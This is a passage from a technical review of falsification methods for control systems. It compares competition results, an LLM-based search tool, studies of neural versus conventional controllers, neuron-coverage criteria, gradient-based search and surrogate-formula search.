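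ATheNA did best on the magnet, the one benchmark in the table with a neural controller. It was helped by a hand-written score that its team added after studying the model. The score rewards a low desired position at 20 seconds and counted for 80% of the total, with robustness making up the other 20%. But when teams could choose their own inputs, random testing needed 38.6 simulations on average, compared with 72.9 for ForeSee, 198.3 for ATheNA and 366.9 for Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry. Ψ-TaLiRo's second algorithm, Part-X, which divides the space of inputs into regions to narrow down where violations occur, needed 15.2.

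Setting each of three control points to its minimum or maximum gives only eight combinations, so before starting a search an engineer can simulate them all to see whether any violates the requirement. Breach's 2020 entry shows a violation at the sixth simulation in all 50 runs, and every tool needed more simulations than that in 2026. The 2020 result predates validation, however, and Breach needed 96 simulations in the class with free inputs, even though its team describes using the same three segments there.

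The ranking depends on which tools take part, as the previous year's results show. FReaK, which also searches an approximation, competed in 2025 but not in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) reports that it was the only tool to break the harder magnet requirement in all ten runs of the fixed format, after 534 simulations on average. It was also the only tool to break the steam condenser requirement, after 45 simulations with free inputs. No tool broke the condenser requirement in 2026, although the benchmark was unchanged.

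Ten runs are also too few for precise averages. ARIsTEO's mean on AFC27 fell from 231 simulations in 2025 to 5.9 in 2026, but its median fell only from 5 to 4, so one or two very long runs probably account for the difference. ForeSee's successful runs on the harder magnet requirement fell from eight to five, which could easily be chance. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures are the same in both years because its team submitted no new results.

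### A language model as the search algorithm

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which uses a large language model for step 8. The model's prompt can label a number as a throttle position, whereas conventional algorithms receive numbers without labels.

The full prompt contains:

- the task, which is to find inputs with negative robustness
- the requirement as an STL formula
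- the names of the relevant outputs
- the name, time and range of every control point, such as "Throttle level at t=0.0s"
- the ten most recent attempts, each with its control points, its robustness and the output at a few moments
- the critical time of each attempt and the output values at that time

The model returns one new list of control points. The program simulates it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The search uses no random samples at the start, so the first simulation tests a list the model proposed.

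The program computes the critical time, the moment that determines the score, from the formula in the same way as the robustness. For "always" it picks the moment with the lowest value, for "eventually" the moment with the highest, and for "and" the part with the smaller margin. When operators are nested, it works from the outermost inwards. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' example, at every moment in the first ten seconds, a signal must be non-negative at some point between one and three seconds later. This requirement comes closest to failing at 2 seconds, for which the window runs from 3 to 5 seconds. The signal is highest in that window at 3 seconds, so that is the critical time. Lowering the signal slightly there reduces the robustness from 0.60 to 0.54. Lowering it at 2 seconds, which is outside the window, would not help.

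The main experiment used GPT-5 mini on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, with freely chosen inputs, ten runs each and at most 100 simulations per run. It left out the engine, which has only the fixed input format. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked tools by success rate and then by mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six it found a violation in the first simulation of every run. The comparison predates the 2026 results, in which a new reinforcement-learning tool, CRLFal, needed an average of 4.5 simulations on a requirement where LLM-Falsifier had led with 17.1. Including that result would reduce LLM-Falsifier's first places from 14 to 13.

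The results on neural controllers are much weaker:

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 1 run of 10, 97 simulations | 10 runs, 2.0 |
| Magnet, harder | 0 | 10 runs, 30.9 |
| Magnet, NNx | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 192.3 |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 runs, 45.1 |

The limit of 100 simulations explains only part of this. Random testing broke the ordinary magnet requirement after 38.6 simulations on average, which suggests that about nine in ten random runs would have succeeded within 100. GLLMPro, with a larger model and 1,500 simulations, broke both the ordinary and the harder requirement in every run of the fixed format, so language models can work here, but it was slower than four of the five other tools in the table on the ordinary one.

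To find out which parts of the prompt matter, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added them one at a time, using the smaller GPT-5 nano. The entries again show successful runs and mean simulations:

| Requirement | Numbers only | + names and formula | + output values | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | 9 / 25.2 | 10 / 1.4 | 10 / 1.4 | 10 / 1.2 |
| AT6a: speed limit while engine speed is low | 7 / 42.6 | 9 / 33.9 | 10 / 15.3 | 10 / 9.7 |
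| CC5: distances in a line of five cars | 10 / 12.0 | 5 / 59.0 | 4 / 49.5 | 7 / 29.0 |
| NNx: magnet | 10 / 1.0 | 10 / 1.0 | 10 / 1.0 | 10 / 1.0 |

Names and the formula helped most where the physics is obvious. Output values helped when the input had to balance two quantities, as in AT6a, where the car must go fast without high engine speed. The critical time helped less there and little elsewhere. The bare numbers worked best on CC5, which has a complicated nested formula.

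Proposals also take time, and GPT-5 mini needed about 82 seconds per iteration on the car benchmark. The method is therefore useful mainly when simulations are slow or resource-intensive, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues acknowledge. They add that it works less well when signal names carry little meaning or when the score changes in steps, as it does for gears.

### Skill or familiarity with the benchmarks

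The competition's models, formulas and earlier results have been public for years, so they may have been in a language model's training data. A prompt with a throttle, a brake range of 0 to 325 and a speed limit of 120 within 20 seconds practically identifies the benchmark. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They attribute the success to the physical meaning of the names, and quote the reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, that "high throttle and low brake" were needed. They caution that this text doesn't show how the GPT-5 models produced their answers.

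Their explanation is sufficient for the speed limit, since anyone who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle first. However, the ablation cannot separate the two explanations, because the names and the formula that convey the physics also identify the benchmark.

GPT-5 nano broke NNx on the first simulation even when the prompt contained no names and no formula, so a natural first guess, such as a constant input, is probably enough. In 2020, Breach broke CC2, one of the same six requirements, on the first simulation in all 50 runs by starting with extreme values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues nevertheless call such success essentially impossible for a purely numerical optimiser. Their table also overstates the contrast with random testing. It shows no successes for random testing on NNx, the harder magnet requirement, the steam condenser and an aircraft benchmark, but according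 to Khandait nobody ran random testing on those four in that class.

LLM-Falsifier's failures are evidence against simple recall. It never broke the steam condenser's requirement or two of the four gear requirements, although these are just as public as the speed limit and other tools had broken them years earlier. Familiarity with the benchmarks may still have helped it break some of the other requirements. A fair test would rename the signals, change the limits and add plants that have never been published. GLLMPro's results can't show whether familiarity helped, because its prompts keep the original signal names.

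## Standard falsification tools applied to neural controllers

A search algorithm that works well on conventional controllers may not work on neural networks. In the first broad comparison, by Song and colleagues, the algorithms missed violations by both kinds of controller, and many of the networks they failed to falsify may have met the requirement. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that falsification falls short on neural controllers.

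### Thirty-two controllers and four algorithms

The nine plants come from seven fields, including driving, engines, chemical reactors and rocket landing. Each model comes with a conventional controller, which the team used unchanged. Five of these controllers use model predictive control, and the other four are PID or similar designs. For the neural versions, the team tried different learning algorithms, network configurations and rewards, and kept the best results. This selection gives the networks some advantage in the comparison.

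In the 100 random tests, the conventional controllers did at least as well as the networks on hard safety for seven of the nine plants. The exceptions were the steam condenser and the water tank, whose PID controllers briefly overshot the permitted error. The networks did worse on the wind turbine and on a system that parks a car.

The team then tried to break the hard safety requirements with four algorithms: Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES from the Breach toolbox, and simulated annealing and SOAR from S-TaLiRo. Each algorithm had 30 runs of up to 300 simulations, for a total of up to 36,000 simulations per controller. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30 and, after the slash, the mean number of simulations in those runs.

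| Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 / 187.7 | 16 / 101.5 | 2 / 148.0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 / 144.0 | 0 | 1 / 147.0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 / 107.9 | 16 / 30.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 / 159.0 | 9 / 98.9 | 1 / 272.0 | 0 |
| Air-fuel, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 / 148.4 | 11 / 157.4 |
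| Air-fuel, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Air-fuel, PPO | 30 / 6.8 | 10 / 28.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Air-fuel, A2C | 30 / 6.1 | 4 / 61.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind turbine, conventional | 30 / 42.9 | 0 | 20 / 65.4 | 30 / 50.9 |
| Wind turbine, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind turbine, PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study's project page, *RQ2*, reports consistent results for the wind turbine. Nelder-Mead and SOAR always falsified the conventional controller, CMA-ES never did, and the four algorithms gave the same result on both networks.

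Adding up the four algorithms gives each controller a total out of 120 runs, which makes it easier to compare all nine plants:

| Plant | Conventional | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 21 | DDPG 2, TD3 41, SAC 11 |
| Air-fuel control | 20 | DDPG 0, PPO 40, A2C 34 |
| Wind turbine | 80 | DDPG 0, PPO 0 |
| Lane keeping | 111 | DDPG 0, PPO 117, A2C 119, SAC 118 |
| Parking | 0 | DDPG 120, TD3 120 |
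| Chemical reactor | 118 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, TD3 0 |
| Rocket landing | 58 | DDPG 120 |
| Steam condenser | 120 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, A2C 0 |
| Water tank | 120 | DDPG 0, TD3 0 |

At least one algorithm found violations in 8 of the 9 conventional controllers and 11 of the 23 networks. The outcome depended heavily on the plant. On six of the nine plants, the networks either all survived or all failed in every run. On the other three (cruise control, air-fuel control and lane keeping), the DDPG network had the fewest violations. This is weak evidence for DDPG as a training method, because the table has only one DDPG network per plant and retraining it from a different random start can give a different controller.

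### What lies behind a falsification rate

Small differences in these tables mean little. An algorithm that succeeds in one run out of 30 on average has a 36% chance of scoring zero in 30 runs. Song and colleagues write that CMA-ES cannot falsify the DDPG cruise control, but Nelder-Mead and simulated annealing each falsified it only once, so the zero for CMA-ES could be chance. Its zero on the conventional wind turbine is much stronger evidence of a weakness, since the other three algorithms succeeded there in 20 to 30 runs.

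Some of the successes also owe little to the algorithm named in the column heading. Nelder-Mead falsified the PPO air-fuel network after 6.8 simulations on average. If Breach began with extreme values here, as it did in the 2020 competition, the violations came from those initial extreme pedal angles or engine speeds, and an engineer could have found them without optimisation.

The results for the air-fuel plant split exactly by toolbox. Both Breach algorithms (Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES) found violations with the PPO and A2C networks but not with the conventional controller, and the reverse was true of both S-TaLiRo algorithms (simulated annealing and SOAR). Because the two algorithms in each toolbox work very differently, the split may come from something else that differs between the toolboxes, such as the format of the input signals. Neither the paper nor the project page gives the number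 of control points or the interpolation rule, which can determine whether a violation is reachable at all. The table therefore compares complete set-ups and can't isolate the effect of the search algorithm.

The wind-turbine results are another reason for caution. Breach's Nelder-Mead search needed 43 simulations on average to violate the pitch limit, and its CMA-ES search never succeeded. In the 2020 competition, Breach had needed only three simulations. The plant and the limit were nominally the same, so something in the set-up probably made the later search harder.

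### Are networks harder to falsify?

Song and colleagues base their case partly on the algorithms' uneven performance. Each of the four did fail completely on at least one controller that another falsified, but performance was uneven on conventional controllers too. Nelder-Mead failed completely only on the conventional air-fuel controller, and it falsified every neural controller that any of the algorithms falsified.

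A fairer comparison leaves out the controllers that no algorithm broke, since they may have no violations to find. That leaves 8 conventional controllers and 11 networks, each tested by four algorithms:

| | Conventional | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Complete misses (no success in 30 runs) | 4 of 32 | 9 of 44 |
| Successful runs | 648 of 960 (68%) | 842 of 1,320 (64%) |
| Successful runs, without controllers that always failed on the first simulation | 528 of 840 (63%) | 482 of 960 (50%) |

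The last row matters because a controller that fails on the first input tried cannot test a search algorithm. The steam condenser's conventional controller and three networks (both for parking and the one for the rocket) fail this way. Without them, the algorithms did somewhat worse on networks than on conventional controllers. But only seven conventional controllers and eight networks remain, and all 13 complete misses occurred on three plants: the cruise control, the engine and the turbine. The choice of plants could therefore easily explain the gap.

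It is also unclear how Song and colleagues chose the controllers for the comparison. They say they ran falsification only on systems that had never violated hard safety in the random tests. But the table includes the conventional controllers for the condenser and the water tank, which had already violated hard safety by overshooting, and the DDPG parking network, which the paper describes as not meeting its hard safety requirement.

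Uneven results are normal in this field. After the 2026 competition, in which most systems had conventional controllers, Khandait and colleagues concluded that no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others.

### Twelve networks without a violation

The case also rests on 12 networks that no algorithm falsified. The paper counts such results as failures of falsification. The project page also describes them as signs of good control, and comments that the zeros for the chemical reactor's networks prove their performance "to a certain extent". Either interpretation could be right for a particular network, but a zero alone is not enough to determine which.

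For some plants, good control is the more plausible explanation for why the search algorithms found no violation. In the random tests, the condenser and water-tank networks gave steady commands without the overshoot that made the PID controllers fail, so finding no violation in these networks seems a poor reason to fault the algorithms.

The wind turbine results are more puzzling, because the networks did worse than the conventional controller on hard safety in the random tests, yet none of the searches found a violation. Perhaps the team dropped a network that failed the random tests, as its selection rule required, and searched only the better ones. The random tests and the searches may also have used different wind signals.

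*RQ2* suggests that networks could be harder to search because their scores might have more local minima, where a search gets stuck, and more points where the score is not differentiable. Song and colleagues did not measure either property. Conventional controllers have similar features, since a saturation block or a switch between modes also puts a kink in the response. None of the four algorithms needs the derivatives of the simulated system, so kinks alone should not stop them.

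Two properties determine how hard a controller is to falsify: how rare its violations are, and how well the robustness score leads the search towards them. A falsification rate mixes them. Suppose an algorithm ignores the score and tests 300 random inputs. Its chance of finding a violation depends only on the share of inputs that cause one:

| Share of inputs that violate the requirement | Chance of success in 300 random tests |
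|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

A falsification rate of 26% could thus come from a controller on which the score does not help the search at all, or from one on which it helps but violations are much rarer. The first case would support the claim that networks need new search methods, while the second would mainly show that the controller seldom fails. To tell them apart, Song and colleagues would have needed to run random testing with the same inputs and the same budget of 300 simulations. Their 100 random signals per controller are too few.

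### The no-free-lunch theorem

Song and colleagues write that their results prove the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two search algorithms that never test the same point twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

To see why, suppose there are three possible inputs, each of which either violates the requirement or does not. That makes eight possible systems. Whichever input an algorithm tests first violates the requirement in exactly four of them. The result gives no information about the other two inputs, because every combination of outcomes occurs equally often. No strategy for choosing the next input can therefore beat another on average.

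The theorem follows from its mathematical assumptions, so it needs no experimental proof, and experiments on 32 controllers cannot prove a statement about all possible problems. It also does not predict what Song and colleagues observed. Under the theorem, one algorithm could win on every controller that engineers care about, as long as it lost on others. Real plants are a special group of problems in which similar input signals usually lead to similar runs, and search algorithms exploit this regularity.

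Nelder-Mead succeeded most often on these 32 controllers, in 438 of its 960 runs, while the other three algorithms each succeeded in 338 to 364. An engineer could also use both Nelder-Mead and simulated annealing. Together they falsified all 19 controllers that any of the four algorithms falsified, although each falsified the DDPG cruise control in only one of 30 runs.

### Combining conventional and neural controllers

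Since each kind of controller did better on some requirements, Song and colleagues tested whether a combination would do better still. They built hybrid controllers for four plants in which a conventional controller and a network both compute a command. The hybrid then determines the final command in one of three ways:

- It picks one of the two commands at random, and picks again every 0.1 seconds or every second.
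- It takes the average of the two.
- It switches according to the situation. For example, one controller may take over when the error exceeds a threshold, and the other may keep the error small once the plant has settled.

They then repeated the falsification experiment. The table gives successful runs out of 120, with the separate controllers for comparison.

| Controller | Cruise control | Air-fuel | Water tank | Chemical reactor |
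|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional alone | 21 | 20 | 120 | 118 |
| Networks alone | 2 to 41 | 0 to 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, every 0.1 s | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, every 1 s | 5 | 59 | 0 | 90 |
| Average | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switching by situation | 13 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Across the four plants, the falsification algorithms found violations of hard safety requirements in 38 runs for the hybrids that switch by situation, 7 for the averaging hybrids and 2 for the hybrids with fast random choice. Song and colleagues still recommend switching and write that it outperforms the other approaches in most cases. Switching has other advantages, such as a small average error in the cruise control, but these don't make up for more violations of a requirement that they say must hold strictly.

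The chemical reactor shows the risk most clearly. None of its networks had a violation when used alone, but the switching hybrid failed in 25 runs, probably because it sometimes switches to the conventional controller, which failed in 118. Adding a second controller helps only if the hybrid avoids using it in situations where it tends to fail.

A slow plant smooths out rapidly changing commands, which helps explain the good results for fast random choice. In the cruise-control model, the car's actual acceleration closes 18% of the gap to a new command in 0.1 seconds and 86% in one second. With a new choice every 0.1 seconds, the car therefore responds almost as if it received the average command, whereas a bad command has time to take effect if each choice lasts a second. This may be why slow random choice did so badly on the engine and the reactor.

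Averaging the controllers' commands can also be unsafe. If a car must brake fully at −3 m/s² to keep its distance, and one controller commands −3 but the other commands +1, the average is −1 and the car gets too close. Random choice also makes testing harder, because the same input signal can pass in one run and fail in the next. A counterexample is repeatable only if the tester also fixes the random choices.

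### More blocks in the diagram

In 2025, Yusuf and Gaaloul looked for the cause of the difficulty in the Simulink models themselves. For eight of the nine plants, all but the water tank, they compared a conventional version with one trained by DRL, counting the blocks, connections and levels of nesting in each. "Relevant" blocks are those that contribute to control, decisions or data processing, which excludes displays and format conversions.

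| Average per model | Conventional | Neural | Increase from these averages | Increase stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 288.8 | 349.1 | 20.9% | 29.2% |
| Relevant blocks | 116.5 | 141.5 | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| Connections of relevant blocks | 274.3 | 312.0 | 13.8% | 20.5% |

The percentages in the paper's summary do not follow from its averages, so the lower figures are safer to quote. The change in size also varies widely between models, with six of the eight growing and two shrinking. The neural condenser has 215 blocks, compared with 61 for the conventional one, while the lane-keeping model shrank from 604 blocks to 210 when a network replaced the predictive controller.

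Yusuf and Gaaloul also report that the neural models had, on average, 1.9 more discrete blocks, 2.5 more logic blocks and 0.2 fewer continuous blocks. They describe this as a shift from continuous to discrete and logical blocks, but the drop in continuous blocks is too small to suggest a move away from continuous control.

Block count is a poor measure of a neural controller's complexity. The network sits inside a single agent block, so a network with thousands of weights can have the same diagram as one with a few dozen. Much of the surrounding diagram is standard wiring, and in their 2026 follow-up Yusuf and Gaaloul concluded that the change from conventional to neural designs is local rather than pervasive. When they showed 13 practitioners a condenser with a neural controller, only five recognised the controller as neural.

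In a rough check using Song and colleagues' results, block count does not predict how hard a model is to falsify. The neural parking model has more blocks than the conventional one (458 against 260), yet every algorithm falsified its networks on the first simulation. The reactor's neural model has fewer blocks than its conventional one (291 against 350), and no algorithm falsified its networks.

### Fault detection in the 2025 study

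Yusuf and Gaaloul ran S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on eight requirements: three for the engine, four for the wind turbine and one for the condenser. They used 30 runs of up to 300 simulations, with DDPG networks as the neural controllers. They found violations of seven requirements on the conventional models and five on the neural ones, though one of the paper's tables gives eight and six. The average number of successful runs per requirement was 26.25 for the conventional models and 18.25 for the neural ones.

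For the conventional models, an average of 26.25 successes over eight requirements makes 210 in total, or 30 for each of the seven broken requirements. The neural models had 146 successes. The condenser accounts for 26 of these, so the tool must have broken the other four broken requirements in all 30 runs. When it could break a requirement on a network at all, it therefore did so in almost every run. Almost all of the difference arises because the tool never broke three of the requirements on the networks, compared with one on the conventional models. One of the three is probably the turbine's pitch limit, which all four of Song and colleagues' algorithms also failed to break on a DDPG network.

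Yusuf and Gaaloul took 0.2 seconds to find a violation of the condenser's requirement with the conventional controller, and 73.9 seconds on average with four neural networks. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the neural models. But in Song and colleagues' experiment, the condenser's conventional controller failed on the first simulation, also after 0.2 seconds. The short time is therefore more likely due to a bad controller than to an easy search.

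The condenser also helps to explain some of the zeros in the 2022 study. Song and colleagues' simulated annealing never found a violation with the condenser's DDPG, PPO or A2C network. Yusuf and Gaaloul, who took their models from earlier studies including that one, used the same algorithm and budget and found violations in 26, 24 and 29 of 30 runs respectively for networks trained with these methods. The main visible difference is the requirement. Song and colleagues allowed the pressure to deviate by 0.5 in either direction, a band twice as wide as Yusuf and Gaaloul's range of 87 to 87.5. If the networks were the same, the search could find violations in them, and the earlier zeros came from the looser requirement.

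## Search methods made for neural controllers

Standard falsification tools use only the score of each run, but an engineer who has trained a controller can also read every weight and record every neuron's output. Several groups have built search methods that use this information. Some methods steer the search towards inputs that activate different neurons, some calculate how a change in the input spreads through the network, and some replace the network with a formula that is faster to run.

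### Which neurons a run activates

Programmers measure the share of a program's lines that their tests execute, since a line that has never run may hide a fault. This measure is useless for a neural network, because every neuron computes an output at every step. Researchers who test image classifiers therefore count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. A controller issues a long series of commands, so how long a neuron stays active and how fast its output changes also matter. For example, braking gently for ten seconds and braking sharply for one second may activate the same neurons.

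Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, in *FalsifAI*, define eight criteria that take time into account. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, give exact formulas for slightly adapted versions, which they use to look for faulty neurons. Suppose the simulator records these outputs for one neuron, along with the largest output among the other neurons in its layer:

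| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This neuron | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Largest other | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Set the output threshold to 1, the threshold for a rise or fall to 0.7, the duration Δ to 2 seconds and k to 1. The run then covers the neuron under six of the eight criteria:

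| Criterion | Condition | Met in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | output above the threshold at some moment | yes, at 2 s |
| Instant top-k | among the k largest outputs in the layer at some moment | yes, at 2 s |
| Timed | output above the threshold throughout some interval of length Δ | yes, from 2 to 4 s |
| Timed top-k | among the k largest throughout some interval of length Δ | no, its longest lead is only from 4 to 5 s |
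| Positive differential | output rises by more than the threshold within Δ | yes, by 1.0 from 1 to 3 s |
| Negative differential | output falls by more than the threshold within Δ | no, by 0.5 at most |
| Monotonic increase | output keeps rising throughout some interval of length Δ | yes, from 0 to 3 s |
| Monotonic decrease | output keeps falling throughout some interval of length Δ | yes, from 3 to 8 s |

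The coverage of a set of tests is the share of neurons that at least one test covers. In a network with 45 hidden neurons, each newly covered neuron adds 2.2 percentage points. A second run like the one in the example would add nothing, but a run that kept this neuron at the top of its layer for two seconds would raise timed top-k coverage.

If the output threshold is too low, the first few runs cover every neuron and coverage stops guiding the search, while a threshold that is too high leaves every neuron uncovered. Lyu and colleagues choose a value between the smallest and largest outputs observed in test runs. They base Δ on the plant's reaction time, which is on the order of seconds for a cruise control.

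### Exploring first, then minimising

The full *FalsifAI* article (2023) criticises robustness as a guide because robustness depends only on the system's output and does not show how thoroughly the tests have explored the network's behaviour over time. *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) describes how the tool adds coverage to the search in two nested loops. The outer loop generates input signals that increase coverage. The inner loop starts from one of these signals and minimises robustness among nearby signals, as a standard tool would.

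Suppose a search on the cruise control has tried several signals in which the lead car drives smoothly, and the smallest gap margin so far is 4 metres. Another signal, in which the lead car alternates between braking and accelerating, has a margin of 9 metres but covers three new neurons. A search guided only by robustness would probably abandon that signal. FalsifAI can start a local search from it, which may find a violation that small changes to the smooth signals would never reach.

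Zhang and colleagues tested FalsifAI on three Simulink plants: the cruise control, the engine's air-fuel control and a DC-to-DC converter, which changes one voltage into another. The evaluation covered six requirements and 18 networks and took more than 12,000 runs. On the cruise control's first requirement, they compared success rates over 30 runs for each of six networks. FalsifAI clearly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo, but it was not always better than Fal_Inp, a variant that tries to cover the space of input signals and ignores the neurons.

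FalsifAI differs from the standard tools in that it deliberately varies its tests and uses neurons to decide which tests count as different. Fal_Inp varies its tests without using neurons, so comparing the two shows whether the neurons help. Where the two perform alike, varied starting points are enough to explain the advantage over Breach and S-TaLiRo.

A second comparison is more favourable to neuron coverage. For each form of guidance, Zhang and colleagues count the benchmarks on which it apparently did best. Timed top-k coverage has five, the timed and positive differential criteria have four each, and the two instant criteria have three each. The other three criteria have two each, and input coverage has one. These counts are too close to show which criterion is best. Picking the winner afterwards would also exaggerate its quality. If eight equally good criteria each succeeded in half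 of 30 runs on average, the luckiest would succeed in about 19.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that the search gets closer to a fault. Suppose one neuron makes the car brake too weakly, but only at high speed. If a gentle stop in the first test covers this neuron, activating it again at high speed doesn't raise coverage. Activating a rarely used neuron may also be harmless. Lyu and colleagues therefore call the criteria proxy measures. In FalsifAI, a misleading criterion wastes simulations but can't produce a false counterexample, because a violation still requires negative robustness.

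The results also don't show that FalsifAI would have found violations in the 12 networks for which Song and colleagues' searches found none. For each plant, the *FalsifAI* code repository contains a Simulink model with a conventional controller, a training data set and a model with a network. This suggests that the networks were trained to imitate the conventional controllers, whereas Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The results date from 2022, so they don't include comparisons with more recent tools.

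Coverage can also be measured over the plant's states. *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) places a bell curve on every state the tests have reached and measures the area under the outline of all the curves. Two states at 20 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 give a score of 2. Adding a third at 25 raises the score only to 2.595, because its curve overlaps with the one at 20. The program then picks states in poorly covered areas and calculates inputs that should take the system there. State coverage is closer to the requirement than neuron coverage, since a violation depends on which states the plant reaches. But the method is designed only to reach varied states, so the tester still has to check the runs for violations. With many state variables, the engineer also has to decide which to cover.

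### Following the slope

A tester who has only the score to go on has to try changes to the input to find out which ones lower it. If the tester can also calculate the slope of every component, a single run is enough to determine how the input at each moment affects the score.

The heated room from the beginning shows the principle. Under Controller A, the number of degrees above 20 follows the rule

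next d = 0.5d + 0.1 + 0.1u

where u is the outdoor temperature. The factor 0.5 combines the plant and the controller: the room keeps 0.9 of its excess warmth, and the controller removes 0.4 of it. For a neural controller, the second number would be the slope of the network at the current state.

Suppose the excess at the fifth step determines the score. One more degree outdoors just before that step raises the excess by 0.1. The same change raises it by only 0.05 if it comes one step earlier, and by 0.025 if it comes two steps earlier, because the controller has more time to correct it. A single calculation gives all five effects by starting with the last one and multiplying by 0.5 for each step back. A black-box search would need an extra simulation for each of the five temperatures to find the same effects. For Controller B, whose flaw makes the factor 1.1, the effects grow with each step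 back, so the search should change the earliest temperature most.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, apply this calculation to closed loops in Simulink. They write the plant and the network as one system, dx/dt = f(x, w), where w is the input signal and x contains the plant's state and, for a recurrent network, the network's memory. One round of the search works as follows:

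1. Simulate the loop. Find the critical time t\*, which determines the score, and the point z\* on the boundary of the unsafe set that the run came closest to.
2. At a series of moments along the run, replace f with a linear approximation, dx/dt = Ax + Bw. The matrices A and B vary over time and contain the slopes of both the plant and the network.
3. Set λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − z\* and calculate λ backwards in time from dλ/dt = −Aᵀλ. (The entries for the network's memory start at zero, because the requirement concerns only the plant.)
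4. Change the input at every moment t by −hBᵀλ(t) and the starting state by −hλ(0), where h is the step size. Cut off any values outside the permitted ranges.
5. Simulate again. If the robustness has fallen, continue from the new input with a larger h. Otherwise, try the same direction with a smaller h.

The vector λ(t) gives the effect of a small change in the state at time t on the squared distance to z\*. Because step 4 can change the input at any moment, the search isn't limited to a fixed list of control points. Such a list can exclude the dangerous signals from the start.

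Yaghoubi and Fainekos call the method gray-box because it needs the linear approximations but not the equations themselves. Simulink can calculate these approximations block by block, including for the network's blocks.

### What the gradients found

The first test used a small artificial system with a five-layer feedforward network. Starting from an input of zero, the local search found a signal for which the output failed to settle in time, with a robustness of −0.00000077. A violation this small could come from the solver's rounding and approximation errors, so it is weak evidence of a fault.

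The second test introduced the steam condenser with a recurrent network, which later became a competition benchmark with the same pressure limits. Its input, the steam flow, may vary between 3.99 and 4.01. Starting from three constant signals, the local search reduced the robustness from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0003, but never below zero. It had reached a local minimum, where every small change to the signal increased the robustness.

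Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combined it with a global search. A standard algorithm runs first, and the gradient search takes over when the algorithm has failed to improve for a while (50 samples in a row for random sampling and 30 for simulated annealing). Each combination had 50 runs of up to 60 seconds:

| Search | Successful runs | Mean simulations | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 s |
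| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with gradients | 50 of 50 | 87.5 | 15.8 s |
| Simulated annealing with gradients | 50 of 50 | 62.3 | 13.1 s |

Each simulation took about 0.2 seconds with gradients instead of 0.1, but the search needed so few simulations that it still finished much sooner. The violations were again small, with an average lowest robustness of about −0.002 in a permitted band 0.5 wide.

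Ramezani and colleagues later violated the condenser's requirement without gradients by using pulse-shaped inputs, so the standard algorithms may have failed in 2018 in large part because of how they built their signals. The gradient method still has a better record on this plant than the tools in the 2026 competition, none of which violated the requirement. Khandait and colleagues report that one of these tools, ATheNA, even had a hand-written score that rewarded large swings in the steam flow towards the end of the run.

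The method succeeded on the condenser, but Yaghoubi and Fainekos designed it for networks whose neurons respond smoothly, such as those that use tanh. Many controllers use neurons that output zero for any negative input. While such a neuron is off, its slope is zero, so the gradient does not indicate that a larger change would switch it on. Yaghoubi and Fainekos expect that techniques for systems with switches would extend the method to these networks, but they did not test this.

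Lack of access to the model is another obstacle. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, object that a controller or plant may be another company's confidential product. This matters less to a manufacturer that trained its own network. If only part of the model is inaccessible, the tester can estimate that part's slopes by changing its inputs slightly and recording the effect, although this is slower and less accurate. Network size is a smaller problem, because the work of linearising a feedforward network grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

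### A formula in place of the network

Shi and colleagues' tool, Synthify, needs no access to the inside of the network. It watches the commands that the network gives and fits a simple formula to them, in which each command is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. For a car that has to follow a road, the result was

steering = 0.207 · angle − 0.313 · distance − 0.272

where the angle is the car's direction relative to the road and the distance is how far its front is from the centre line. These three numbers stand in for a network with hidden layers of 300, 250 and 200 neurons.

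To find the numbers, Synthify uses an evolution strategy. It adds random changes to the current values to create 50 variants, compares each variant's commands with the network's, and shifts the values towards the variants that match best. The search then takes place with the formula as the controller:

1. Choose one part of the requirement, such as "the car stays less than 2 metres to the left of the centre line".
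2. Use simulated annealing to look for an input that violates this part.
3. When a violation appears, run the original network on the same input.
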